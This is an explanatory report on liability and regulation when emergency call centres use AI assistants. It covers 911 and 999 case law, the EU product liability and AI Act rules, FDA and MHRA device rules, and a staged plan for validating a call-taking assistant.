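In California, a public body is liable for an injury only if a statute makes it liable. The California Supreme Court applied this rule to 911 calls in *Eastburn v. Regional Fire Protection Authority* (2003). Felicia Eastburn, aged three, received an electric shock in the bath, and her parents alleged that the dispatcher failed to send help. They also argued that the agencies had a duty to take care over staffing, training and guidelines for handling calls. The courts dismissed the case before trial, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

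The court found no statute that made the agencies directly liable. The agencies could be liable for a dispatcher's conduct, but only if the dispatcher had acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. Gross negligence means "the want of even scant care" or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. The same limit protects the dispatcher personally. The parents said the dispatcher had put them on hold, but the court thought this would hardly amount to gross negligence.

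The family in the invented case would probably lose in California. A call-taker who accepts a plausible summary during a busy call may be careless, but that is much less serious than showing no care at all. The family would have a stronger case if staff had repeatedly warned that the assistant left out medicines and a supervisor had told them to accept its priorities anyway.

Under New York's special-duty rule, a city or county is liable for carelessness in services such as policing only if it had a special relationship with the injured person. The leading 911 case is the New York Court of Appeals' *De Long v. County of Erie* (1983). Amalia De Long called 911 at 9:29 one morning in 1976 to report a burglar at 319 Victoria Boulevard in Kenmore, a village next to Buffalo. The call lasted about 14 seconds. The call-taker said "Okay, right away", but wrote down number 219 and assumed she meant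 Victoria Avenue in Buffalo. Police found no such address, and at 9:34 the dispatcher closed the call because he thought it was fake. At about 9:42 a witness saw Mrs De Long run out of her house with fatal stab wounds.

The court upheld an $800,000 award. The call-taker's promise was crucial, because Mrs De Long lived about 1,300 feet from the Kenmore police station and might have left the house if she had not expected help. The judges added that some mistakes are inevitable in emergency work and will not always justify damages.

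The daughter in the invented case also relied on a promise, but she was not the patient. In *Laratro v. City of New York*, the New York Court of Appeals refused to find a special relationship where a friend or bystander had made the contact and relied on it. A daughter who lived with her father would probably have a better case than a neighbour. The family would also have to show that relying on the promise was justified. In *Maldovan v. County of Erie*, which later came before the same court, a lower appeals court had dismissed the claim because the plaintiff could not show this.

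### The call-taker and the centre in England

The Court of Appeal held in *Kent v. Griffiths & Ors* (2000) that an English ambulance service can owe a duty of care as soon as it accepts a call. A doctor rang the London Ambulance Service at 16:25 for a woman having an asthma attack, and the service agreed to send an ambulance. Staff twice told callers that it would arrive within minutes, but it did not arrive until 17:05. The patient stopped breathing and suffered brain damage. The trial judge found that the ambulance should have arrived at least 14 minutes earlier, which would very probably have prevented this, and awarded her £362,377.

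The duty has limits. Lord Woolf, who gave the judgment, stressed that an ambulance had been available and that no other patient needed it. He thought a court would be unlikely to find negligence if a crew at an accident misjudged whom to take first. A complaint that the service had too few ambulances might not be suitable for a court. If every ambulance had been busy on the night of the invented call, the service could therefore use the shortage in its defence.

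In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), the UK Supreme Court dealt with wrong information given by staff without clinical training. Michael Darnley, aged 26, went to a London emergency department after a blow to the head. A receptionist told him he would wait up to four or five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes, collapsed at home and suffered permanent brain damage. The trial judge found that he would have made a nearly full recovery if he had collapsed in the hospital.

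The lower courts rejected the patient's claim, partly because they did not want to give receptionists a new legal duty. The Supreme Court ruled that the hospital trust already had a duty not to mislead patients, whichever member of staff spoke to them. The staff member's role affects only how much skill a patient can expect. A receptionist need not give medical advice but must take as much care as an averagely competent receptionist would.

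By the same reasoning, an English court would probably compare the call-taker in the invented case with an averagely competent call-taker. Someone who had just heard the words "blood thinners" might be expected to notice that they were missing from a short summary. If the centre had left call-takers no time to check, the family could also argue that the centre was careless. A duty of care would probably still exist even though a computer had written the misleading words. The judges in Mr Darnley's case thought the hospital could have given patients the right information through a receptionist, a leaflet or a notice.

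Such claims are less likely to succeed against police and fire services. In *Kent*, Lord Woolf distinguished ambulance services from fire brigades, which have no general duty to answer a call for help, and from the police, whose main duty is to the public as a whole. A call handler's promise can still help make a service responsible for someone's safety. *Assumption of responsibility* (2019), a barrister's article for Deka Chambers, discusses a case in which a judge held a police force responsible for a suicidal woman's safety, partly because the call handler had told the woman's mother that she need do no more. The article criticises this reasoning as unconvincing.

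The UK Supreme Court has since explained in *Tindall* that the test for whether a public body made matters worse is to compare what happened with what would have happened if the body had done nothing. If the daughter would otherwise have driven her father to hospital, the promise of an ambulance made matters worse.

### The protocol owner

The protocol's owner has a good answer to the hypothetical claim, because the protocol gave the right priority and the assistant left out the fact that mattered. But coroners found that the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch protocol did not ask about blood thinners. If the script in this example had shared that gap, the call-taker could have followed every instruction and still chosen the wrong priority, and the family's complaint would be about the script itself.

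None of these judgments decides whether a private protocol owner owes a duty to patients. English judges approach new situations by comparing them with established ones. The family could argue that the owner knows call-takers will read its questions word for word and that patients depend on the result. The owner could reply that it never dealt with the patient and that each service decides what response to send for each code.

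### The software supplier in the United States

California's statute protects public bodies and emergency rescue personnel, whom it defines as members of fire departments and similar agencies, but it does not mention software suppliers. Under Section 771.053 of the Texas Legislature's *Health and Safety Code*, a "developer of software used in providing 9-1-1 service" is liable only for harm caused by gross negligence, recklessness or intentional misconduct. *Section 772.407* (1995) of the same code covers service suppliers and equipment makers but does not mention software developers.

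Section 771.053 may not cover an assistant that suggests priorities, because the code defines 911 service as a communications service that connects callers to an answering centre, and the assistant in the invented case was used after the caller was connected. But the section also covers any "other entity involved in providing 9-1-1 service", and a supplier could argue that answering a call is part of the service.

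The history of the law favours the narrower reading. Texas added software developers in 2013, and the House Research Organization's *Extending liability coverage to next-generation 9-1-1 services* (2013) summarises the arguments. Supporters wanted to treat newer technologies, such as internet calls and text messages, like older telephone services. Opponents thought private companies should remain liable for ordinary negligence. Neither side mentioned software that judges how ill a patient is.

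Texas courts have also made it hard to win a case about delay. In 2017 a babysitter called 911 three times for Brandon Alex, a seven-month-old boy who had fallen from a daybed. She spent more than 40 minutes on hold, and he died soon after reaching the hospital. His family sued T-Mobile, blaming its technology, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered their claim dismissed in *Alex v. T-Mobile USA, Inc* (2019).

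The judges relied on the Texas Supreme Court's *City of Dallas v. Sanchez*, a 2016 case about a faulty 911 phone system and a fatal overdose. Under its rule, using property in a way that only delays treatment does not legally cause the injury. The family would therefore have lost even if they had proved gross negligence. In its second ruling in *Alex v. T-Mobile USA, Inc.*, the Fifth Circuit also applied the immunity to T-Systems, a technology company. Both companies faced claims about technology for making 911 calls, so the rulings do not settle how courts would treat a triage assistant.

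The US federal *Wireless Communications and Public Safety Act of 1999* gives a centre and its "vendors" at least the same protection for newer kinds of 911 call as they would have for older kinds. It only extends existing protection, so if a state gives a centre's software supplier none on landline calls, the Act gives it none on mobile calls.

### The software supplier in the European Union

The family can also bring a product liability claim, which does not require them to show that anyone was careless. They have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly counts software as a product. Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) lists AI systems and software supplied as an online service among the products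 the directive covers.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the old rules, although a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Each member state also has to write the directive into national law. In late summer 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and five countries had made no known public progress. Northern Ireland also has to adopt the new rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, but England does not.

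A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its instructions, its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. If a product is meant to prevent harm, they also consider whether it failed to do so. A single bad summary might not prove a defect, since people may not be entitled to expect a language model to be perfect. The family would have a stronger case if the assistant often left out medicines, or if it suggested a priority without showing which facts it had used.

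Proving this would normally require the supplier's test results and error reports. A family with a plausible claim can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the supplier to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The directive then helps the family with several presumptions:

- The court presumes a defect if the supplier fails to disclose the required evidence, if the product had an obvious malfunction, or if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Those rules may include parts of the EU AI Act.
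- If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely.

The supplier can try to rebut each presumption. It can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may exclude or limit this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it with an exception for genetic engineering. A supplier that controls its software after sale cannot escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect.

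A call centre can also count as a manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. A centre that turned a transcription tool into one that suggests priorities might qualify through that modification. But putting a product into service means using it "in the course of a commercial activity", so a public ambulance service could argue that the directive does not cover its own use. The family could still sue the centre under ordinary national law.

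### Whether following the protocol is a defence

Oslo's call-takers followed their protocol closely, in part because they thought it would protect them from complaints. The judgments offer some support for this. In *De Long*, the call-taker had broken the 911 manual by not getting the caller's name, full street address and municipality, and not repeating the details back. The dispatcher had also skipped the procedure for nonexistent addresses. In *Darnley*, the receptionists knew the standard procedure for head injuries, and nobody could explain why one of them had not followed it. Both courts treated these departures from procedure as evidence of carelessness.

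Following the protocol is good evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive. Staff in both cases had departed from procedure, so the judges did not have to rule on staff who follow it. A call-taker of average competence may have to do more than read the script. NHS Pathways training, for example, requires call-takers to ask further questions when an answer is unclear.

The defence also works poorly when a call-taker relies on a generative assistant. In the invented case, the protocol gave a higher priority to patients on blood thinners, so the call-taker departed from it by accepting the assistant's suggestion, perhaps without noticing. If the centre had instructed staff to accept the assistant's priorities, that instruction would strengthen the call-taker's defence and weaken the centre's.

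A supplier cannot easily rely on a protocol as a defence either. Under the directive, it has a defence if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but a private protocol that a service has chosen to license is not normally a legal requirement.

### Whether the call-taker takes the blame for the tool

Suppliers often describe their tools as assistants and leave the decision to a person. The supplier in the invented case might argue that the call-taker is responsible for the death because he or she heard about the blood thinners and could have corrected the summary.

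This argument largely fails under the directive. If a defective product and another person's mistake, here the call-taker's, both cause the harm, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced. It can be reduced if the victim was at fault, but the father did nothing wrong. A contract or user agreement cannot limit what the supplier owes the family. The contract between the supplier and the centre could still matter, because the directive leaves in place national rules on dividing the cost. A centre that had agreed to cover the supplier's losses might end up paying.

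A warning to check every summary could help the supplier show that the product was safe, because courts consider instructions when deciding whether a product is defective. But they also consider foreseeable use, which includes busy staff sometimes accepting a wrong suggestion. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers followed rankings marked as uncertain almost as often as those marked as confident.

American law is less consistent. In *De Long*, the jury held the county and the city each 50% responsible, so the dispatcher's failure to follow up did not excuse the call-taker's original error. A jury could divide the blame between a call-taker's employer and a software supplier in the same way if neither had immunity. If Texas courts read Section 771.053 broadly, it might protect the supplier as well as the centre, and the family could then receive nothing even if both had been careless.

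The supplier does have a good argument if the tool made no difference. The mistake was the call-taker's alone if they chose the low priority before the summary appeared, or if they dismissed a clear warning about blood thinners that the assistant had displayed.

### Causation and the records

To prove that the wrong suggestion caused the death, the family has to show that the call-taker would have chosen a higher priority without it, that an ambulance would then have arrived sooner, and that the father would have survived with the earlier arrival.

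Suppose the call-taker would have chosen the higher priority, but no ambulance could have reached the house before 21:10. The wrong priority then delayed the ambulance by 30 minutes, and a surgeon would have to judge whether treatment 30 minutes earlier would probably have saved him. The promise of an ambulance may have delayed his treatment much longer. If the drive to hospital takes 20 minutes, his daughter could have driven him there by 20:20, while an ambulance that arrived at 21:40 could not have got him there before about 22:00. The centre's careless reassurance could therefore be easier to link to the death than the assistant's wrong priority.

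In *Kent*, the judge found that an ambulance arriving 14 minutes earlier would probably have prevented the injury. The doctor said she would probably have asked the patient's husband to drive if she had known about the 40-minute wait. In Texas, the rule from *Sanchez* could defeat the same claim, however long the delay was.

Courts often decide these questions from records. The recording in *De Long* showed exactly what the call-taker had asked and promised. In *Kent*, the crew's record gave the arrival time as 16:47, but the judge found that a crew member had falsified it and that the ambulance had arrived 18 minutes later. In *Darnley*, neither receptionist remembered the conversation, and each could describe only her usual practice, so the judge relied on the account of the friend who had been there.

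To review a decision made with a generative assistant, the centre would need a record of what was on the call-taker's screen, which a recording of the call does not show. It would need the transcript the assistant received, the exact summary and suggestion, the time each appeared, and what the call-taker did next. It would also need the versions of the model, its instructions and the protocol in use. The original summary has to be saved because running the model again months later might produce a different one, especially after an update.

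These records could support the call-taker if they show that the summary appeared two seconds before the call-taker had to decide, or the supplier if they show that it stayed on screen for a minute with the blood thinners highlighted. If only the audio were recorded, the court would hear the daughter mention blood thinners and the call-taker choose a low priority, and the call-taker would struggle to prove that the assistant had played any part.

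## Rules for AI that classifies emergency calls

The European Union's AI Act sets duties that suppliers and call centres must meet before and during the use of AI systems. Most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Point 5(d) of the Act's Annex III lists as high-risk those intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", as quoted in RAYVN's *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act*. The same point covers systems that dispatch police, fire or medical services or set their priority, and systems for emergency patient triage.

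Software must also meet the Act's definition of an AI system, as datalawgy notes in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. An AI system infers from its input how to produce its output, so programs that only carry out rules written by people fall outside the definition. MPDS and NHS Pathways use such rules to turn answers into priorities, so the Act probably does not cover them. It would cover models like those in the Copenhagen and Swedish trials, which learned from past calls. A service could therefore have high-risk duties for a tool that raises five alerts a day, but not for the script that sets the priority of every call.

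### Duties of the supplier and the call centre

| Duty | Supplier | Call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions for use |
| Data quality | Train and test on relevant, representative data | Supply suitable input, where the centre controls it |
| Logging | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
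| Human oversight | Let staff understand, ignore and override the output | Assign trained people with the authority to do so |
| Accuracy | Reach an "appropriate" level and state it in the instructions | None specific |
| Monitoring after release | Collect and analyse data on performance | Watch the system in use, and suspend it if it may be dangerous |
| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities within 15 days, or 10 after a death | Tell the supplier and the authorities immediately |
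| Rights assessment | None | Before first use, assess who could be harmed and how |

The accuracy duty sets no minimum sensitivity or positive predictive value. A cardiac arrest model whose alerts are right 18% of the time could comply if the supplier stated that figure and could show that the false alarms were an acceptable risk. Suppliers of emergency-call tools that are not medical devices check their own compliance, without outside approval.

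The legal minimum of six months is a short time to keep logs. The coroner's report on Theo Tuikubulau came out more than three years after he died. If an AI system had helped to set his priority, a centre that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the evidence years before the report. Other laws may require longer storage, but a centre would be wise to keep logs long enough to cover inquests and lawsuits.

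The rights assessment applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, so it covers most emergency centres. A centre must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system could harm, and what staff will do if something goes wrong. For a call-taking assistant, those groups would include people who speak the local language badly and people who describe symptoms in unusual ways.

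Suppliers still lack agreed technical tests for most of these duties. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

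### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 29 June, the EU's member states gave final approval to a delay, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the amendments were in force by the end of July. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties on risk management, data and human oversight did not change, according to Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

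A system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but according to datalawgy, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public ambulance service that bought an assistant in 2027 could therefore use it for nearly three years without the high-risk duties applying. It is an open question whether replacing the underlying language model would count as a significant design change and so bring the duties into force sooner.

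One duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Suppliers must design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the amendments did not delay this duty.

### A transcript, a summary, a priority and an agent

The best guide to what point 5(d) covers is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. The guidelines are not law, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

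Software that suggests a priority for emergency calls is the clearest example of a high-risk system. The Commission classes a system as high-risk if its supplier intends it to assign a level of urgency to emergency calls, even if a call-taker makes the final decision. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so a supplier cannot avoid that category by adding it.

The Commission places transcription software outside point 5(d), even if it also picks out keywords from a panicked caller. But it classes as high-risk an assistant that transcribes the call, compares it with past calls and checks for signs of a life-threatening emergency, which is close to what Corti's model did in Copenhagen. The Commission reasons that the second tool evaluates the call itself, while the first helps the call-taker do so. The distinction is small in practice, because highlighting "not breathing" and leaving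 "has a cold" unmarked already involves evaluating which words matter. Transcription can also become part of a high-risk system if the transcript feeds a tool that suggests a priority, because the Commission then assesses the two together.

The Commission's examples for emergency calls do not include call summaries. The nearest is a device that shows a commander at a disaster the casualties' locations and body temperatures. The Commission exempts it because it arranges known facts without evaluating them, so its task is narrow or preparatory under Article 6(3). A supplier could argue that a call summary does the same. But the exemption does not apply if the output materially influences the decision on an individual case, and a summary that omits a patient's use of blood thinners can do that. The supplier's argument is stronger for a summary written for the crew after dispatch than for one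 the call-taker reads before choosing a priority.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers systems that evaluate calls without classifying them. The Act refers to systems that "evaluate and classify" calls, while the draft guidelines use "evaluate or classify" in one paragraph and "and" in the next. A system that writes a summary describing a caller as "confused, possibly drunk" evaluates the call without putting it in a category, so its coverage could depend on whether "and" or "or" applies.

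An AI agent on a non-emergency line is also hard to classify, because the line takes noise complaints but may also receive emergency calls, such as a report of chest pain. The Commission takes its concept of an emergency call from telecoms law, where the caller's aim is to get emergency help, and a caller with chest pain has that aim whichever number they dial. It also classes as high-risk a tool that screens queued calls and alerts staff to life-threatening ones, much as the agent does.

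A supplier could reply that it intends the agent only for routine matters and that the transfer is a safety net. If regulators accepted that, the duties on accuracy and monitoring would not cover the agent's most dangerous error, a missed emergency. The agent would still have to make clear that it is an AI.

Some of these tools may also be medical devices under EU law. A device that needs an outside body's approval is high-risk under a separate provision, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date that provision starts to apply. An assistant that suggests ambulance priorities could therefore have eight months longer to comply than one that suggests police priorities.

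### US device law and urgent decisions

The United States regulates some of the same software as medical devices. Congress has excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration reads that exclusion. The law is binding, but the guidance only sets out the agency's current thinking. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

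1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from the body.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms.
3. It supports a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The fourth criterion is the hardest for emergency call software to meet. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet it, because the user is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The agency also says that urgency increases automation bias. Its examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke, from a patient's information and alerts a professional. The alerts tested in Copenhagen would closely fit that description.

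An earlier version of the guidance also treated time-critical software as failing the third criterion. The FDA removed most of that language in 2026, according to the National Law Review, but the change makes little practical difference to emergency alerts because they still fail the fourth criterion.

The third criterion raises a separate problem, because many 911 call-takers are not health care professionals. The FDA states that software advising patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, which would seem to cover a tool like ChatCPR if it coached a bystander directly. The first criterion could also matter if a model analysed the audio for gasping instead of analysing the symptoms reported in a transcript. It would then resemble another of the FDA's examples of a device, software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough.

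The rules are less clear for summaries. The FDA lists patient summaries among the functions that can go unregulated, but its examples are documents such as discharge papers, which a doctor has time to read. A summary shown seconds before a dispatch decision probably does not meet the fourth criterion.

The status of ProQA, the main American protocol software, is also unclear. Priority Dispatch calls it a "decision support tool" and tells customers that they still decide how to dispatch. But ProQA supports urgent decisions by people who often have no clinical training, so on a strict reading it would have difficulty meeting the third and fourth criteria. Even so, the FDA can choose not to enforce its requirements for software it considers low-risk.

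### Device and clinical-safety rules in the United Kingdom

NHS England lists NHS Pathways, one of Britain's two protocols, as a Class 1 medical device, the lowest risk class. The manufacturer of a Class 1 device declares that it meets the rules and registers it with the regulator, according to the trade site MedDeviceGuide. Software that allows direct diagnosis belongs in Class IIa and needs a certificate from an outside body. NHS Pathways is not in Class IIa because it sorts patients by urgency without diagnosing them, although a wrong priority can be as dangerous as a wrong diagnosis. Whether MPDS is also a device in Britain is less certain.

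In July 2026 the regulator, the MHRA, published advice on software that listens to medical conversations. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) places software that produces a transcript or a plain summary outside medical device law if a clinician reviews the output and it adds nothing to what the speakers said. Software that suggests diagnoses or treatments is a device, even if it carries a disclaimer. A summary tool also becomes a device if its maker claims in marketing that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

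The MHRA's examples involve clinicians talking to patients, so applying them to 999 calls takes some guesswork. Software that suggests an ambulance priority would probably count as a medical device, since NHS Pathways does. Software that summarises the call probably would not, but the MHRA assumes that a clinician corrects the summary before it goes into the record. A call-taker who has no clinical training and acts on the summary during the call is less likely to catch errors.

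Health IT systems in England must meet clinical-safety standards even if they fall outside medical device law, according to *Advice note on software in a medical context* (2024) from IPEM, a professional body for medical physicists and engineers. The standard DCB0129 applies to the software's maker, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that puts it into use. Each must name a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and make a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable. An ambulance service using software that writes summaries, for example, would have to record "the summary omits a medicine" as a hazard and show what it had done about it.

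English ambulance services also have to use an approved triage system for 999 calls, and NHS England (2025) has approved only NHS Pathways and MPDS. A service could therefore use a generative assistant alongside one of these systems, but not in place of it.

### Guidance, standards and state law for US call centres

US federal guidance on AI in 911 centres is voluntary, and little of it concerns accuracy. CISA advises centres to have an implementation plan, to inventory their data, encrypt it and limit access to it, and to include AI in their risk assessments for keeping services running. These steps would help protect a centre from an attack, but a centre that followed them all could still use an assistant that often omits medicines. NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, has published case studies that mostly promote the technology.

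The National Emergency Number Association (NENA) and APCO International write voluntary standards, which become binding if a state or county adopts them or a contract requires them. Their joint quality-assurance standard sets the 2% minimum for call reviews, and NENA's call-processing standard sets a target of answering 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds. Both predate today's generative assistants. The second gives centres an incentive to count a call as answered when an AI agent picks up, because they can then meet the target while the caller still waits for a person. In an NTIA case study, the director of the New Orleans centre welcomes better compliance with answer times since it adopted AI, but doesn't explain how the centre counts the agent's calls.

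State law can add binding duties even where it does not mention emergency calls. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a general AI law passed in 2025, requires government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, even if it is obvious. New Orleans relies on callers noticing that the AI agent's voice is not human. A Texas agency could not rely on that, although a European centre perhaps could.

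Local rules may restrict an assistant more than any of these. Sacramento County EMS Agency's *Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD)*, a draft policy from 2022, requires every centre that takes medical calls to use an approved dispatch protocol. A centre could breach such a rule if its assistant led call-takers to skip protocol questions, even if the FDA had no objection to the software.

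## A validation and monitoring plan for a generative call-taking assistant

Suppose a centre wants an assistant that reads a live transcript of each emergency call and suggests the next question. When the patient needs first aid, it also suggests an instruction for the caller. Only the call-taker speaks to the caller, and they can ignore any suggestion and set the priority with the usual protocol software. The centre could test this assistant in five stages: recorded calls, silent running, simulated calls, a randomised trial and a limited release. Before the first stage, the centre has to decide whether the assistant may write its own instructions or only choose from approved ones.

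### Approved text or free generation

An assistant that writes freely can give an instruction that no doctor has checked. Salvi and colleagues listed twelve dangerous errors in first-aid advice, such as removing an object stuck in a wound or giving water to an unconscious person, and used four AI models to check answers for them. At least one found such an error in 16 of 41 answers from a small model, and in 9 and 11 answers from two versions with extra training. All four agreed on only 6, 4 and 4 of these answers, respectively, so a centre would still need doctors to mark its tests.

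A larger model also gave some unsafe advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested an assistant based on GPT-4o in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma treat most patients. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with the assistant's most serious warning and judged 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 clearly so. A newer model would probably do better, but even a tenth of the rate of clearly unsafe advice would mean 11 unsafe instructions in 10,000.

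With restricted output, the language model only picks an item from a list that the service's doctors have approved, and the screen shows the stored text. An ordinary program can also block dangerous choices, for example by withholding the instruction to turn a patient on his side until the call-taker has recorded normal breathing. The assistant can still pick the wrong item, but reviewers can count wrong choices much more easily than they can judge new text.

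Call-takers may find a wrong choice harder to notice if the wording is official. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions and then saw an AI answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in 48 decisions the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 of these cases when they thought no citation supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap, but approved wording could plausibly mislead call-takers in the same way.

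Restricted output also preserves bad wording, such as the question about "a deathly colour" that Roman Barr's father did not understand. Doctors can reduce this problem by approving several versions of each question, and call-takers can still explain a question in their own words. Approved text is the safer choice for a first release. If the centre later wants free generation, it will have to repeat all five stages.

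### Where the pass marks come from

Three reporting checklists cover parts of this work. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to report studies of prediction models, which would include tests of how well the assistant recognises cardiac arrest on recorded calls. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) covers the first small-scale use with real patients. Its checklist, DECIDE-AI, includes items on the training staff received, the errors found and how often staff disagreed with the system. CONSORT-AI, published as *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, adds 14 items to the usual checklist for randomised trials.

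None of the three sets a pass mark. Vasey and colleagues write that following their checklist does not show that a study was done well. The only published thresholds in the table below come from the American Heart Association. Its *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* recommends that half of all arrests be recognised within 90 seconds of the call connecting, and that half of callers who give compressions on instruction start within 150 seconds. The other figures are proposals, which the centre's doctors should settle before testing starts so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

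| Stage | Main measure | Pass condition | Reason to stop | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded calls | Harmful instructions and correct next questions | No harmful instruction in 3,000 consecutive calls; no group of callers more than 10 points below average (proposals) | A harmful instruction that the team cannot explain and prevent | TRIPOD+AI |
| Silent running | Missed arrests in which the assistant offered useful help in time | At least 45%, with 99% of calls processed (proposals) | Below 22% | None specific |
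| Simulated calls | Harmful errors after a deliberately wrong suggestion | At most 10 points more than without the assistant (proposal) | More harmful errors overall with the assistant than without it | None specific |
| Randomised trial | Recognition of cardiac arrest | A statistically significant rise (proposal); median times under 90 and 150 seconds (American Heart Association) | The safety board finds probable harm | DECIDE-AI for the opening phase, CONSORT-AI for the trial |
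| Limited release | Harmful instructions and missed emergencies | Six months with results no worse than in the trial (proposal) | Serious harm linked to the assistant, or a failed fallback drill | None specific |

Meeting the two time targets would not prove that patients benefit. *Evaluation of telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation recommendations for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* examined 2,574 arrests and reported odds ratios for survival of 1.01 for the recognition target and 0.99 for the compression target, where 1 means no association. The confidence intervals are so narrow that these ratios may be for each extra second of delay rather than for meeting the target. If so, the effects would be larger but in opposite directions.

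### Recorded calls

Reviewers should listen to each recording and write down the acceptable next questions before seeing the assistant's suggestions. A suggestion should count as useful only if it appears before the call-taker asks the question. The team should also run the assistant on each call once with an automatic transcript and once with a transcript typed by a person. If a mistake disappears with the typed transcript, speech recognition caused it.

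The first sample should be 3,000 consecutive calls, so that it contains the normal mix of problems. Even if reviewers find no harmful instructions, the true rate may be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* calls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, or 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 calls.

Copenhagen's centre handles about 130,000 calls a year, so that bound would still allow up to 130 harmful instructions a year. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 calls with no harmful instructions, or about 5,000 hours of listening at ten minutes a call. A single harmful instruction in 3,000 calls would raise the bound to about 1 in 630. If reviewers overlook half of all harmful instructions, the bound doubles.

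The result is also weak evidence about the most dangerous calls, because 3,000 ordinary calls would include only about 20 cardiac arrests. If the assistant gave no harmful instruction in those 20, the true rate of harmful instructions in cardiac arrest calls could still be as high as 14%. The centre therefore needs separate collections of about 300 calls each for cardiac arrests, sick children, callers who have strong accents or speak little of the local language, and noisy lines. If the assistant gives no harmful instruction in a group's 300 calls, the upper bound on the rate for that group is 1%.

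No single centre is likely to have 300 recordings of drownings or difficult births. Centres could pool recordings or use actors, and should report those results separately. They should also keep all these collections separate from the consecutive calls, so that the extra cardiac arrests do not inflate the positive predictive value.

### Silent running

Silent running shows whether the assistant works with the centre's own phones, software and callers. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published from 2015 to 2025, but no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most of the evaluations reported technical accuracy, and far fewer checked the system's output against what was wrong with the patient. Silent results can also contribute to a safety case. An NHS team used them to help prepare the one required by DCB0160 for a chest X-ray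 tool, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

The most useful result for a call-taking assistant is how much it could improve on what call-takers achieve without it. Blomberg and colleagues report that call-takers recognised 77.5% of the 1,110 cardiac arrests in the Copenhagen trial. Raising that to 82.5% would mean recognising 5 more arrests in every 100, or 22% of the 22.5 they miss. An assistant that offers useful help in fewer than 22% of missed arrests cannot produce that gain, even if call-takers follow every suggestion.

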